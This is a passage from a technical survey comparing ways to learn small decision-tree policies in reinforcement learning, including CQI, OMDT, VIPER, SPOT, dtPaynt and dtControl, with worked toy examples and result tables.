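For the pole test, the gain is $0.4 \times [0.5 \times (14-10) + 0.5 \times (12-10)] = 1.2$. For the cart test, it is $0.4 \times [0.5 \times (16-10) + 0.5 \times (4-10)] = 0$. The expected return depends heavily on the cart's position, so a method that splits wherever returns differ would accept this split too. CQI assigns it zero gain because pushing left is best on both sides.

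Whether CQI makes the pole split depends on a threshold. The threshold starts high, and CQI multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step without a split. As soon as the best candidate's gain exceeds the threshold, CQI makes that split and resets the threshold to its starting value. The threshold takes about 21,000 steps to fall below 1.2 from a starting value of 10, and about 159,000 steps from 10 million. The longer wait gives the estimates time to settle and lets CQI choose the best split.

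Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a task in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with Pyeatt's 2003 method, which they considered the best earlier way of learning a tree by reinforcement learning. After searching for good settings for both, they trained each for 500,000 steps and averaged ten runs:

| Method | Average size in nodes | Average reward per episode | Standard deviation of reward |
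|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

The sizes appear to include leaves. If so, the smallest trees have only three tests, compared with almost 100 for Pyeatt's method. One of the ten runs tuned for size failed, with a reward of about −103, and the other nine averaged −18.8. The trees tuned for reward have about three times as many tests but scored only 0.2 points higher than those nine, which suggests that most of their tests did little.

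CQI earns more reward than Pyeatt's method mostly because it is more reliable. The best run of Pyeatt's method scored −19.58, only about one point below CQI's average, but the worst scored −182.57. When Roth and colleagues made Pyeatt's method wait longer before splitting, its trees shrank to about 20 nodes and it failed to learn, averaging a reward of about −103.

### Why the trees kept growing

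Like its predecessors, CQI is a greedy method. In 2024, Vos and Verwer pointed out that neither Policy Tree nor CQI can change a split after making it, which makes it hard to recover from mistakes. If the root test is poor, the agent can only add more tests below it, often repeating the same correction in both branches.

Mistaken splits are most likely early on, when the agent knows least, because each Q-value update relies on an estimate for the next state that may still be far off. Returns from a leaf can also change because the agent has learned to act better elsewhere. A method that splits a leaf when its returns seem to come from two distributions may then split because of this change over time rather than a difference between states. Mistakes also increase with the number of candidate splits. If a leaf has 40 candidates and none of them matters, a statistical test with a 5% error rate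 will still accept two on average. Das Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that noise can lead Policy Tree to make useless splits, which also slow down learning because each new leaf receives less data. They suggest pruning these splits but did not try it.

CQI's threshold only delays such splits, because it keeps falling towards zero. Exploration makes the problem worse because the gain formula compares each side's best action with the action the agent has just taken, even if that action was random. If the CartPole agent above had pushed right while exploring, the useless cart test would show a gain of $0.4 \times [0.5 \times (16-9) + 0.5 \times (4-9)] = 0.4$. In a leaf with no useful split, a threshold that started at 10 would fall low enough to allow this split after about 32,000 steps.

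The size of a CQI tree therefore depends heavily on the length of training. With a starting threshold of 10 million and gains of roughly the size in the example, 500,000 steps leave time for only three splits. All ten trees that Roth and colleagues tuned for size had seven nodes, the number three splits produce. Above a starting threshold of 100 million, the reward collapsed because the agent no longer had time to make enough splits. The threshold and training time together set a rough limit on tree size, which the user has to find by trial and error.

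### Tree ensembles for fitted Q-iteration

Rebuilding the tree from scratch is one way to avoid permanent splits. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) does this with fitted Q-iteration. The method starts from a fixed record of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It first fits a model that predicts the reward from the state and action. In every later round, it adds to each recorded reward the discounted value that the previous model predicts for the best action in the next state, and fits a new model to these totals. After $N$ rounds, the model predicts the return over $N$ steps.

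Ernst and colleagues can guarantee that the predictions converge only if the trees' tests stay the same from round to round. Their "extremely randomized" trees lack this guarantee because they are rebuilt every round, using the data to choose among random tests. They still consistently did better than trees with fixed, completely random tests. In both cases, the predictions stay bounded because every leaf averages the totals that reach it. Rebuilding also ties the method to recorded data, a restriction that *Tree-Based On-Line Reinforcement Learning* tries to remove.

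These models consist of trees but are not readable policies. The ensembles average 50 trees to reduce the effect of noise, so someone checking a choice between two actions would have to follow 100 paths and compare two averages. Ernst and colleagues also tried single trees, but these too predict values from a state and an action, so a reader would have to go through the tree once for each action to learn what the agent will do.

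### Comparisons with distilled trees

The experiments with trees grown during learning give almost no evidence on whether direct learning beats distillation. The G algorithm, both versions of U-Tree and Pyeatt's methods came before DAgger. Das Gupta and colleagues compared Policy Tree only with variants of itself and with the unsplit policy. Roth and colleagues used Pyeatt's method as their only baseline, although VIPER had appeared a year earlier. They report detailed results for one task and mention similar preliminary results elsewhere without giving figures.

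The closest thing to a comparison is the cart-pole experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which a single-tree version of fitted Q-iteration performed far worse than VIPER. This is evidence against one way of learning a tree directly, on an easy task. The experiment did not include CQI or U-Tree.

Later direct methods stopped adding permanent splits one at a time. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, which Topin and Veloso developed with other colleagues after helping to design CQI, reformulated an algorithm similar to U-Tree so that a neural network could learn which tests to make. Vos and Verwer's OMDT and DTPO do not make permanent splits either.

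## Optimal trees by integer programming, compared with imitation

Measuring the imitation gap on a task requires the best tree of a given size, or one known to be close to it. For small tasks with a known model, Vos and Verwer's method OMDT can find such trees by writing the search as a single optimisation problem and giving it to a solver.

### Policies as a linear program

Without a limit on size, finding the best policy is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknown numbers under linear constraints. The unknowns are the occupancies $x_{s,a}$. Each one counts how often the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$. The return is then the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by its occupancy:

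$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a)$$

The occupancies must also be consistent with the way the task works. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another state:

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s'$ to $s$. Every set of non-negative numbers $x_{s,a}$ that satisfies these equations corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_{s,a} / \sum_{a'} x_{s,a'}$. Solvers can handle linear programs with many thousands of unknowns, but the constraints so far do not require the policy to be simple.

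### Adding the tree

OMDT fixes the shape of the tree in advance, for example a full tree of depth 3 with seven tests and eight leaves. It then adds unknowns that must be either 0 or 1. For each node $m$ and each possible test $q$, $b_{m,q}$ is 1 if the node uses that test. For each leaf $\ell$ and each action $a$, $c_{\ell,a}$ is 1 if the leaf takes that action. Every node uses exactly one test and every leaf takes exactly one action:

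$$\sum_q b_{m,q} = 1, \qquad \sum_a c_{\ell,a} = 1$$

The number of possible tests is finite because the MDP has finitely many states. If a coordinate runs from 1 to 12, only 11 thresholds divide the states differently.

The next constraints carry each state down the tree. Let $q(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ passes test $q$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$d_{s,m} = \sum_q b_{m,q}\, q(s)$$

is the answer that state $s$ gets at node $m$. A state reaches leaf $\ell$ if it gets a yes at every node in a set $Y_\ell$ and a no at every node in a set $N_\ell$. Let $\pi_{s,a}$ be 1 if the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$, with $\sum_a \pi_{s,a} = 1$. For every state, leaf and action, OMDT requires

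$$\pi_{s,a} \;\ge\; c_{\ell,a} - \sum_{m \in Y_\ell} (1 - d_{s,m}) - \sum_{m \in N_\ell} d_{s,m}$$

At the leaf a state reaches, both sums are zero, so the policy must take that leaf's action in that state. For every other leaf, at least one test on the path to it sends the state down the other branch, so the right-hand side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect.

One last constraint connects the tree to the occupancies:

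$$x_{s,a} \le M\, \pi_{s,a}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If the tree does not take action $a$ in state $s$, the occupancy of that pair is 0. If it does, the constraint should not limit the occupancy, so $M$ must be at least the largest possible occupancy. Summing the consistency equations over all states gives $\sum x = 1 + \gamma \sum x$, so the occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and no single one can exceed that.

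### A corridor with a gap

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and receives a reward of 10 for leaving through an exit after cell 3. The floor has a gap between cells 2 and 3. In each cell the robot can walk or jump, and both actions move it forward one cell, except that walking in cell 2 drops it into the gap and ends the episode without the exit reward. Each jump subtracts 1 from the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to walk, jump and walk, for a return of $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 10 = 7.2$.

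This policy needs two tests, one on each side of cell 2. With a single test on the cell number, six policies remain:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | jump | jump | 6.39 |
| jump | jump | walk | 6.20 |
| jump | jump | jump | 5.39 |
| walk | walk | walk | 0 |
| walk | walk | jump | 0 |
| jump | walk | walk | −1 |

OMDT would choose the first. It sets the root test to "is the cell number at most 1?", the yes leaf to "walk" and the no leaf to "jump". The occupancies are 1 for walking in cell 1, 0.9 for jumping in cell 2 and 0.81 for jumping in cell 3. The limit forces one unnecessary jump, which happens in cell 3 because discounting reduces the loss from it there.

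A policy that walks or jumps at random earns about 2.90, so the normalised return of the best one-test tree is $(6.39 - 2.90)/(7.2 - 2.90) = 0.81$. Always walking earns less than the random policy, so its normalised return is negative.

Imitation cannot pick out the best tree here. Three of the six policies disagree with the optimal policy in exactly one cell, and one of these always walks and falls into the gap. VIPER rules that policy out by weighting the three cells 1, 8 and 1. The first two rows still tie, because the weights do not reflect that a mistake in cell 3 happens later.

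### Proving that no better tree exists

The 0-or-1 unknowns make the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which is much harder to solve than an ordinary linear program. Solvers usually begin by letting these unknowns take fractional values. This gives an upper bound on the return of any tree, because allowing fractions only adds possibilities. The solver then picks one fractional unknown, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and bounds each copy separately. It drops any copy whose bound is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far, and splits the remaining copies in the same way. When no copies are left, the best tree found is optimal. If time runs out first, the solver still returns its best tree, along with a bound on how much better another tree could be.

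The first bound can be very loose. In the corridor, suppose every leaf is "90% walk, 10% jump". The last constraint then allows an occupancy of up to $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ for jumping and 9 for walking, which is enough for the unrestricted optimal policy. The bound is therefore 7.2 whatever the root test is, and it falls only when the solver starts to fix the actions at the leaves. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the constraint is even looser, because $M$ is 100 and a 1% share allows an occupancy of 1.

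### Results on 13 tasks

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small MDPs, limiting both to trees of depth 3. Each OMDT run had a two-hour limit, and they repeated the experiment three times. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy instead of a neural network.

They count 11 wins for OMDT, but three of these are ties. OMDT did strictly better on eight tasks, and VIPER did better on the other two. The scores on three tasks show how widely the results varied:

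| Task | OMDT, normalised return | VIPER, normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 12 by 12 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| xor | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The solver proved that its tree was optimal on seven of the 13 tasks. On the other six, a better tree of depth 3 may exist, so optimal trees may outperform VIPER by more than OMDT's trees did.

On tic-tac-toe, VIPER found a better tree than OMDT did. OMDT's score also fell from 0.61 at depth 2 to 0.43 at depth 3, even though every tree of depth 2 can be written as a tree of depth 3. A complete search would therefore have scored at least 0.61 at depth 3, but the solver ran out of time.

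The size of the integer program helps explain this. The version of tic-tac-toe that Andriushchenko and colleagues list has 2,424 states, 27 features and nine actions, while FrozenLake has 144 states, two coordinates and four actions. At depth 3, OMDT chooses among a similar number of possible tests per node, 27 in tic-tac-toe and 22 in FrozenLake. But the constraint that routes states down the tree applies to every combination of state, leaf and action, which makes $144 \times 8 \times 4 = 4{,}608$ constraints for FrozenLake and $2{,}424 \times 8 \times 9 = 174{,}528$ for tic-tac-toe. The solver must handle all of them each time it computes a bound.

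Andriushchenko and colleagues reran OMDT on 11 of the 13 tasks, not including Xor, with depths up to 8 and a limit of 20 minutes on one processor core. OMDT did about as well as their own solver on small models and found slightly better trees on FrozenLake 12 by 12. It usually reached the time limit without proving its tree optimal. Their solver outperformed OMDT on larger models, and *SPOT* (2025) reports that a newer method did too.

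### Copying the optimal policy exactly

A tree without a size limit can copy the optimal policy in every state, so it has no imitation gap and the only question is how large it must be. Vos and Verwer used the tool dtControl to build such trees. On a task where a robot moves through a 5 by 5 by 5 grid, the exact copy had 68 nodes, compared with 7 for OMDT's tree of depth 3. The 68 must include only tests, since a binary tree always has an odd number of nodes when leaves are counted.

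*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) splits greedily, like CART, using entropy ($-\sum_a p_a \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of states with action $a$) as its measure of impurity. It continues until every leaf contains only one action. A learner that has to generalise to new data would stop earlier, but dtControl starts from controllers that have been proved correct, and the proof might not hold for a tree that differed from the controller in even one state.

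The contrast between 7 and 68 tests overstates how many an exact copy needs. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes its tree-building algorithm as heuristic, because finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so a copy with fewer than 68 tests may exist. An exact copy also covers states that the policy never visits. Andriushchenko and colleagues sometimes got a 5- to 10-fold reduction by removing such states, along with the goal states. The same reduction here would bring 68 tests down to between 7 and 14, though nobody has shown that this task would shrink that much.

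The choice between equally good actions also affects tree size. Ashok and colleagues give an extreme example, a controller that keeps ten rooms within a temperature range using heaters in two of them. In many of its 26,244 states, several actions are safe. A tree that records all the safe actions has 8,648 tests. Choosing one safe action per state by a fixed rule before building the tree reduces this to 2,703. Ashok and colleagues instead choose while building the tree. At each node, they give every state the safe action that is most common among the states there, and they repeat this after each split. The resulting tree has three tests and reads the temperature in only two rooms.

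An optimal policy has less freedom than a safe one, because it can only choose between actions tied for the highest value. Still, a single optimal policy from a solver that breaks ties arbitrarily isn't the fairest target for a tree to copy.

In their own comparison with dtControl, Andriushchenko and colleagues did remove the unvisited states first, and direct search still found much smaller trees on most tasks. On an inventory task, it found an optimal policy with 16 times fewer tests than the exact copy. On six others, it found trees with a normalised return above 0.9 that were 3 to 5 times smaller on average. But on tic-tac-toe and one other task, the exact copy had fewer tests than the optimal tree from direct search, because the search minimises depth, not size. Each copy took less than two seconds to produce, while the search was allowed up to 20 minutes for every depth.

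### Tests spent on states the tree never reaches

Vos and Verwer say VIPER does poorly on FrozenLake because it uses up tests copying the teacher in parts of the grid that the tree itself does not visit. In OMDT's formulation, using a test this way does not increase the return, because a state the tree never reaches has zero occupancies and the action there contributes nothing.

VIPER also trains on states that the student visits. In the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, only the first batch of states comes from the teacher, so after ten rounds with equal numbers of episodes, nine tenths of the episodes come from students. But VIPER keeps every recorded state, including those that only the teacher or an abandoned tree visited, so the current tree may use tests on these states that it could have used on states along its own route. The teacher's share of the states can also be well above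 a tenth, because a policy that survives for a long time records more states per episode than one that soon falls into a hole.

VIPER's labels cause a further difficulty. Even on the student's own route, they record the teacher's actions, which may lead back to a route that only the teacher can follow. The best tree of a limited size may therefore have to choose different actions from the teacher's in the states it visits most.

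Results at different depths support Vos and Verwer's explanation. On the 8-by-8 and 12-by-12 versions of FrozenLake, VIPER's return fell when they raised the depth limit from 2 to 3. On a fixed set of examples, an extra level can't make a CART tree less accurate, because splitting a leaf never increases the number of examples the tree gets wrong. The deeper trees therefore had more capacity to match the teacher, so their lower return is difficult to explain if copying the teacher more closely always helps. This isn't proof, because VIPER collects different examples at each depth, and with three repeats the drop could be due to chance.

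### Imitation or greedy fitting?

OMDT maximises return and optimises the whole tree at once, while VIPER copies a teacher and fits its trees with greedy CART. A difference in their scores could come from either the objective or the method of fitting the tree.

Xor is the clearest case, and the loss there comes from CART. The next state in this task is random whatever the agent does, so every policy visits the same states equally often, and no tree can waste tests on states it never reaches. OMDT's score of 1.00 also means that some tree of depth 3 is as good as the best unrestricted policy. Unless the teacher breaks ties awkwardly, that tree copies the teacher perfectly, and a learner that searched for the best imitation would have found it. The loss of 0.66 therefore measures how far CART falls short of the best tree for its own examples, rather than a gap caused by the imitation objective.

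The "both high or both low" pattern that CART misses is called XOR. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) prove in *Breiman meets Bellman* that CART's first split on XOR is arbitrary, and that a greedy tree of depth 2 does worse than the best tree of that depth, which labels every point correctly.

VIPER could use a third level, which would be enough with unlimited data. After an arbitrary first split on one feature, each side still contains equal amounts of both labels. Within each side, however, the high and low halves of the other feature now contain unequal amounts, so splitting that feature in the middle improves the separation of the labels. A third level can then complete the pattern. With a limited sample, chance differences between the labels determine the first split. These differences tend to favour splits that cut off a few points at one end of a feature's range, which leaves the rest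 of the pattern almost as hard to split as before.

Irrelevant features make the problem far worse. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives a bound for an xor pattern in which two of $d$ features matter. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with at most $2^{\delta(d-1)/2 - 2}$ examples, the expected squared error of any greedy tree is at least $1 - \delta$ times the variance of the pattern. With 101 features and $\delta = 0.5$, a greedy tree would on average leave at least half of the variance unexplained even with 8 million examples. With only two features, the bound covers only sample sizes below one, so it places no limit on greedy trees in that case.

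Most data are not like xor. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy CART trees of the same maximum depth. In its own experiments, on 109 real datasets and some synthetic ones, more data did not close the gap at a fixed depth limit. Collecting more episodes would therefore not, by itself, reliably close the gap for VIPER.

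A gap of one or two points can have a large effect in a task with many steps, because errors accumulate. An agent that errs in 2% of its steps has a 64% chance of at least one error in 50 steps, and next to a hole in FrozenLake one error can end the episode. Greedy fitting may therefore account for part of the difference on FrozenLake, where VIPER scored 0.49 below OMDT. Running VIPER with an optimal tree learner in place of CART, with everything else unchanged, would separate the effect of greedy fitting from that of imitation. Vos and Verwer's comparison has no such run, so it measures the shortfall of VIPER as people normally use it, not of imitation as such.

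### An exact teacher and a known model

Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal teacher, which ruled out teacher error, a common explanation for a poor student. All the performance that VIPER lost on these tasks therefore came from collecting the states, copying the teacher or fitting the tree. In ordinary use, errors by a neural network teacher would add to these losses.

However, an exact teacher is not necessarily the easiest to copy. A solver that breaks ties arbitrarily can give neighbouring states different actions, as in the four-cell grid. A neural network's actions might vary less from one state to the next, which might make them easier for a small tree to copy. The experiment does not test this, so it does not show how large the gap would be with a typical neural teacher.

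OMDT's advantage also depends on having the full model, whereas VIPER needs only a teacher and a simulator. The 11 tasks that Andriushchenko and colleagues reused have between 16 and 2,424 states. CartPole's states are continuous, so OMDT could handle it only after someone divided them into cells and estimated the transitions between cells. The proof of optimality would then apply to the discretized version.

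## Faster searches for optimal trees

OMDT encodes the whole task and tree as one integer program, and the solver usually runs out of time on tasks with a few thousand states. Later methods break the search into smaller problems. They still choose the tree by its return but differ in what they guarantee about the result.

### Why subtrees depend on each other

For ordinary classification, dynamic programming can find the best left and right subtrees separately for each possible root test. This works because a tree's errors on a fixed list of examples are the left subtree's errors on the examples that go left plus the right subtree's errors on the rest. With 100 possible tests, this reduces the search for the best depth-3 tree from $10^{14}$ combinations to about $100 \times 2 \times 100 \times 2 \times 100 = 4$ million. STreeD, a program that van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović introduced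 in 2023, applies this method to other objectives that separate in the same way.

A policy's return usually doesn't separate like this. As *SPOT* points out, decisions in one state affect which other states the agent encounters, so there is no fixed list of examples to divide.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A, but half the time it jams and ends the episode. The right door always opens and leads to room B. Each room has two levers. The right lever earns 10 in room A, the left lever earns 8 in room B, and the other two earn nothing. The tree's only test is whether the agent is in the hall, so both rooms share a leaf. Without discounting, the four possible trees earn:

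| Hall | Rooms | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0 |
| left | right | 5 |
| right | left | 8 |
| right | right | 0 |

The best action for the rooms depends on which door the agent takes. A search that considered only the rooms and weighted them equally would choose "right" because 10 is more than 8. The best possible return would then be 5.

Dynamic programming does work if actions don't affect later states, as in Vos and Verwer's xor task. Finding the best tree is then a classification problem.

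### SPOT: one improvement at a time

SPOT makes the states independent by holding their values fixed while it improves the tree:

1. Start with any policy. Compute the value of every state under it, and a weight $\Phi(s)$ for how often it visits each state.
2. Compute the Q-value of every action in every state under the current policy.
3. Find the tree with the highest weighted sum of these Q-values:

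$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} \sum_s \Phi(s)\, Q^{\text{old}}(s, \pi(s))$$

4. Evaluate the new tree and return to step 2. When time runs out, keep the best tree found so far.

In step 3, each state contributes its own term regardless of what the tree does in other states. Dynamic programming could therefore solve this step, but SPOT uses branch-and-bound. It branches only on the variables that describe the tree, such as the feature and threshold of each test and the action at each leaf. These determine which leaf each state reaches, so the number of variables to branch on doesn't grow with the number of states.

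SPOT bounds the score of a set of trees by finding the best tree in the set separately for each state and adding up the weighted Q-values. Suppose the current tree goes left in the hall and right in the rooms, and every state has a weight of 1. The highest Q-values are 5 in the hall, 10 in room A and 8 in room B, so no tree can score more than 23 in this step. If the room leaf is "right", the bound falls to $5 + 10 + 0 = 15$, and one tree reaches it. If the leaf is "left", the bound is only $5 + 0 + 8 = 13$, so the search can drop all trees with that leaf together.

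This calculation is quick and can easily be split across several processors. On FireWire, a 4,093-state model of a network protocol, the commercial solver Gurobi took 11,528 seconds to solve one step, while *SPOT* took 16 seconds on ten processor cores. On tic-tac-toe, neither finished within about four hours.

The search in step 3 provably converges to the best tree for that step, but that tree may not be the best overall. In the example above, the step returns the tree it started with, which earns 5, and never finds the tree that earns 8. *SPOT* proves convergence to the overall optimum only when a tree within the size limit can represent an optimal policy and all weights are positive. The proof also assumes that a tree can represent the improved policy at every step. Trees that expressive could copy the optimal policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover the tight size limits that cause an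 imitation gap.

The result also depends on how SPOT weights states. If SPOT started from the tree that earns 8 and weighted states by visits, room A would have a weight of 0 and the tree would stay the same. With equal weights, the room leaf would switch to "right" and the new tree would earn nothing. *SPOT* used equal weights in its experiments. It also stopped each step after five minutes and held about half of the tree's parameters fixed, so even the individual steps did not always find their best tree.

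### SPOT's results on nine tasks

*SPOT* compares the method with OMDT on nine tasks, with a depth limit of 3 and an hour for each run. In a second version, SPOT starts from a tree that OMDT found in five minutes. The scores are normalised returns:

| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT started from OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
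| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| CSMA 2-4 | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.0001 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| WLAN 0 | 2,954 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| WLAN 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The paper emphasises percentage gains over OMDT, which are misleading when OMDT's score is close to zero. On CSMA 2-2, a model of stations sharing a network, the score rises from 0.0005 to 0.0029, a gain of 506%, although both trees are about as good as acting at random. On the tiger task, the version that starts from OMDT scores 0.16 lower, which is a far larger change but only a 20% drop. The one large improvement at this depth is on FireWire, and SPOT achieves it only when it starts from OMDT's tree.

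The results at depth 4 are better evidence that SPOT can handle larger problems. OMDT's score on WLAN 1 falls to 0.377 because its program becomes too large to solve well in an hour, while SPOT still reaches 0.997. On FireWire, SPOT reaches 0.637 without using OMDT.

OMDT is the only other method in these experiments, so they don't show whether direct search beats distillation. Including VIPER might have changed the comparison. It scored 0.80 on tic-tac-toe in Vos and Verwer's experiments, also at depth 3, whereas every method in the table scores about −1. If the two papers normalise returns in the same way, the trees in the table play far worse than a random player.

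*SPOT* also presents its tiger tree as an example of readability, though readers can easily assume that a short tree tests more than it does. The tree covers 625 states with eight rules, and one rule supposedly moves the tiger up when it is below the antelope. But that rule only tests whether the tiger is in the lower part of the grid. If the antelope is in the bottom row and the tiger is just above it, the rule as described would move the tiger away from the antelope.

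### dtPaynt: discarding whole families of trees

dtPaynt, the solver that Andriushchenko and colleagues developed, keeps the true return as its objective throughout. It searches families of trees with the same shape:

1. Start with the family of all trees of a given depth.
2. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family would take there, and remove all other actions from the MDP.
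3. Solve this smaller MDP without requiring the policy to be a tree. Its optimal return is at least as high as that of any tree in the family.
4. If this return is no higher than that of the best tree so far, discard the family.
5. Otherwise, use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold, to look for a tree in the family that represents the policy. If there is one, it is the best tree in the family. Record it and discard the rest.
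6. If there isn't one, split the family in two and return to step 2 with each part.

The SMT solver also helps choose how to split the family of trees. When no tree in the family fits, the solver returns a small set of constraints that contradict each other. dtPaynt then looks for two trees that differ in only one choice, such as the action at one leaf, and between them take the right action in every state involved in the contradiction. It splits the family on that choice.

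The corridor with a gap, where no one-test tree can represent the best policy, shows how this works. If the test compares the cell number with 1 or 2, a "yes" means a low number and cell 3 always goes to the "no" leaf:

| Family | Best policy in the smaller MDP | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all one-test trees | walk, jump, walk | 7.20 | no tree fits, so split on the "no" leaf |
| "no" leaf jumps | walk, jump, jump | 6.39 | a tree fits, so record it |
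| "no" leaf walks | walk, jump, walk | 7.20 | no tree fits, so split on the "yes" leaf |
| "no" leaf walks, "yes" leaf jumps | jump, jump, walk | 6.20 | discard |
| both leaves walk | walk, walk, walk | 0 | discard |

The search has now proved that 6.39 is the best possible return. Discarding families of trees saves little work when there are only six policies to compare, but in a larger task one family can contain billions of trees.

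In the hall example, dtPaynt would find the best tree immediately. The optimal unrestricted policy goes right in the hall and left in room B, and never reaches room A. dtPaynt requires the tree to match this policy only in the states it reaches, so the tree that earns 8 meets this requirement.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that dtPaynt finds the best tree of the chosen depth if it runs to completion. In their 168 comparisons with OMDT (21 tasks at eight depths each), both methods usually ran out of time, so most of dtPaynt's trees are not proven optimal.

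dtPaynt's trees were still good on the 11 larger tasks, with up to about 10,000 states, where OMDT did not beat it at any depth. On three of these tasks, dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum, while OMDT barely improved on always taking the same action. dtPaynt searches the depths in order and keeps the best tree found so far, so a higher depth limit usually helps it, whereas OMDT tends to have more difficulty as depth increases.

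### The random fallback action

In many models, some actions are available only in certain states. If a dtPaynt leaf specifies an unavailable action, the policy chooses at random from the available ones. The tree then doesn't need tests to determine which actions are available, which can make it much smaller. But a reader can no longer tell from the tree alone what the agent will do. The reader also needs to know which actions are available in each state, and even then some choices are random.

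This rule explains some of dtPaynt's most impressive results. On a model with a million states, it found an optimal tree with no tests, while dtControl's tree, which copied a policy exactly, had 393,000 tests. The model describes processes that pass tokens to each other until only one token is left. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) found that in a smaller version of the same protocol, this happens with probability 1 under every policy. The number of states is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, since a huge model may contain no decisions that matter.

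To compare dtPaynt with OMDT, Andriushchenko and colleagues had to make every action available in every state, because the existing version of OMDT requires it. The 168 comparisons therefore don't depend on this advantage.

### Trading return for size

Searching directly lets the user give up a little return for a much smaller tree. On a model of a consensus protocol with 6,161 states, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a tree with 10 tests and a normalised return of 0.93. The tree dtControl builds to copy the optimal policy exactly has about 38 times as many tests.

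The trade isn't always worthwhile. On a version of FireWire with 1.1 million states, dtControl took one second to copy the optimal policy exactly with 12 tests. dtPaynt took 52 minutes to find a tree with 8 tests and a normalised return of 0.85. Removing four tests reduced the normalised return by 15%, though 12 tests were already few enough to read. On another version, both trees were optimal, but dtPaynt's had 14 tests and dtControl's had 12, because dtPaynt minimises depth instead of the number of tests.

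Direct search and copying can also work together. On a network model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt failed to find a good small tree by itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues started instead from dtControl's copy, which had 236 tests and a depth of 19. They had dtPaynt search for a smaller replacement for one subtree at a time, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged. After 30 minutes and 24 replacements, the tree had 22 tests and a depth of 6, and had lost less than 1% of the optimal return. A second tree, for a larger version of the consensus protocol, shrank less, from 841 tests to 452.

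This method avoids the mistake of solving subtrees in isolation, because it evaluates every replacement by the return of the whole tree. But it can miss improvements that require changing two subtrees together. In the hall example, changing either leaf of the tree with a return of 5 reduces the return to 0, so a search that changes one leaf at a time would never reach the tree with a return of 8.

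Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a full method in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*. The method alternates between learning trees from optimal policies and shrinking parts of those trees. They report much smaller trees on MDPs too large for optimal tree learners.

### Copying only the decisions that matter

Kinská and colleagues' 2026 tool, dtControl 2+ε, uses distillation. OMDT and dtPaynt fix the depth and maximise the return, whereas dtControl 2+ε fixes the largest acceptable loss, ε, and searches for a small tree. It guarantees that the tree's loss is within ε, but not that the tree is the smallest possible.

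The tool first computes an optimal policy from the full model and records alternative actions that are equally good. When the task is to reach a goal, it allows only the optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. Without this restriction, a tree could send the agent back and forth forever between two neighbouring states, because each may have an optimal route through the other.

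Next, it removes states where the choice of action makes little or no difference, and states that no remaining policy can reach. On average, less than 1% of the states are left. The tool fits a tree to them greedily, like CART, and can weight each state by the difference in value between its best and worst actions, much as VIPER does. It then tries replacing pairs of leaves with a single leaf, computes the exact value of each resulting tree, and keeps the replacement that loses the least value. It repeats this until every further replacement would exceed ε.

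Kinská and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot on a hillside that slides south 10% of the time and has to avoid obstacles on its way to a goal. A decision tree that copies the optimal policy exactly has 16 tests. Removing irrelevant decisions leaves 10, with no loss of value. Letting the probability of reaching the goal fall by 0.001 leaves two, and the robot then goes up to the top edge, right, and down.

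They tested the tool on 38 models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. With ε set to 0.01, its best trees had at most seven tests on 30 of the models. On 18 of these, the tree had no tests and chose the same action everywhere, again with random choices where that action was unavailable. dtPaynt produced a result on only 15 of the 38 models, and on nine of those its tree was larger. The best trees are the smallest from 12 settings, but a set of three settings, run within a similar time limit to the competitors, also did well.

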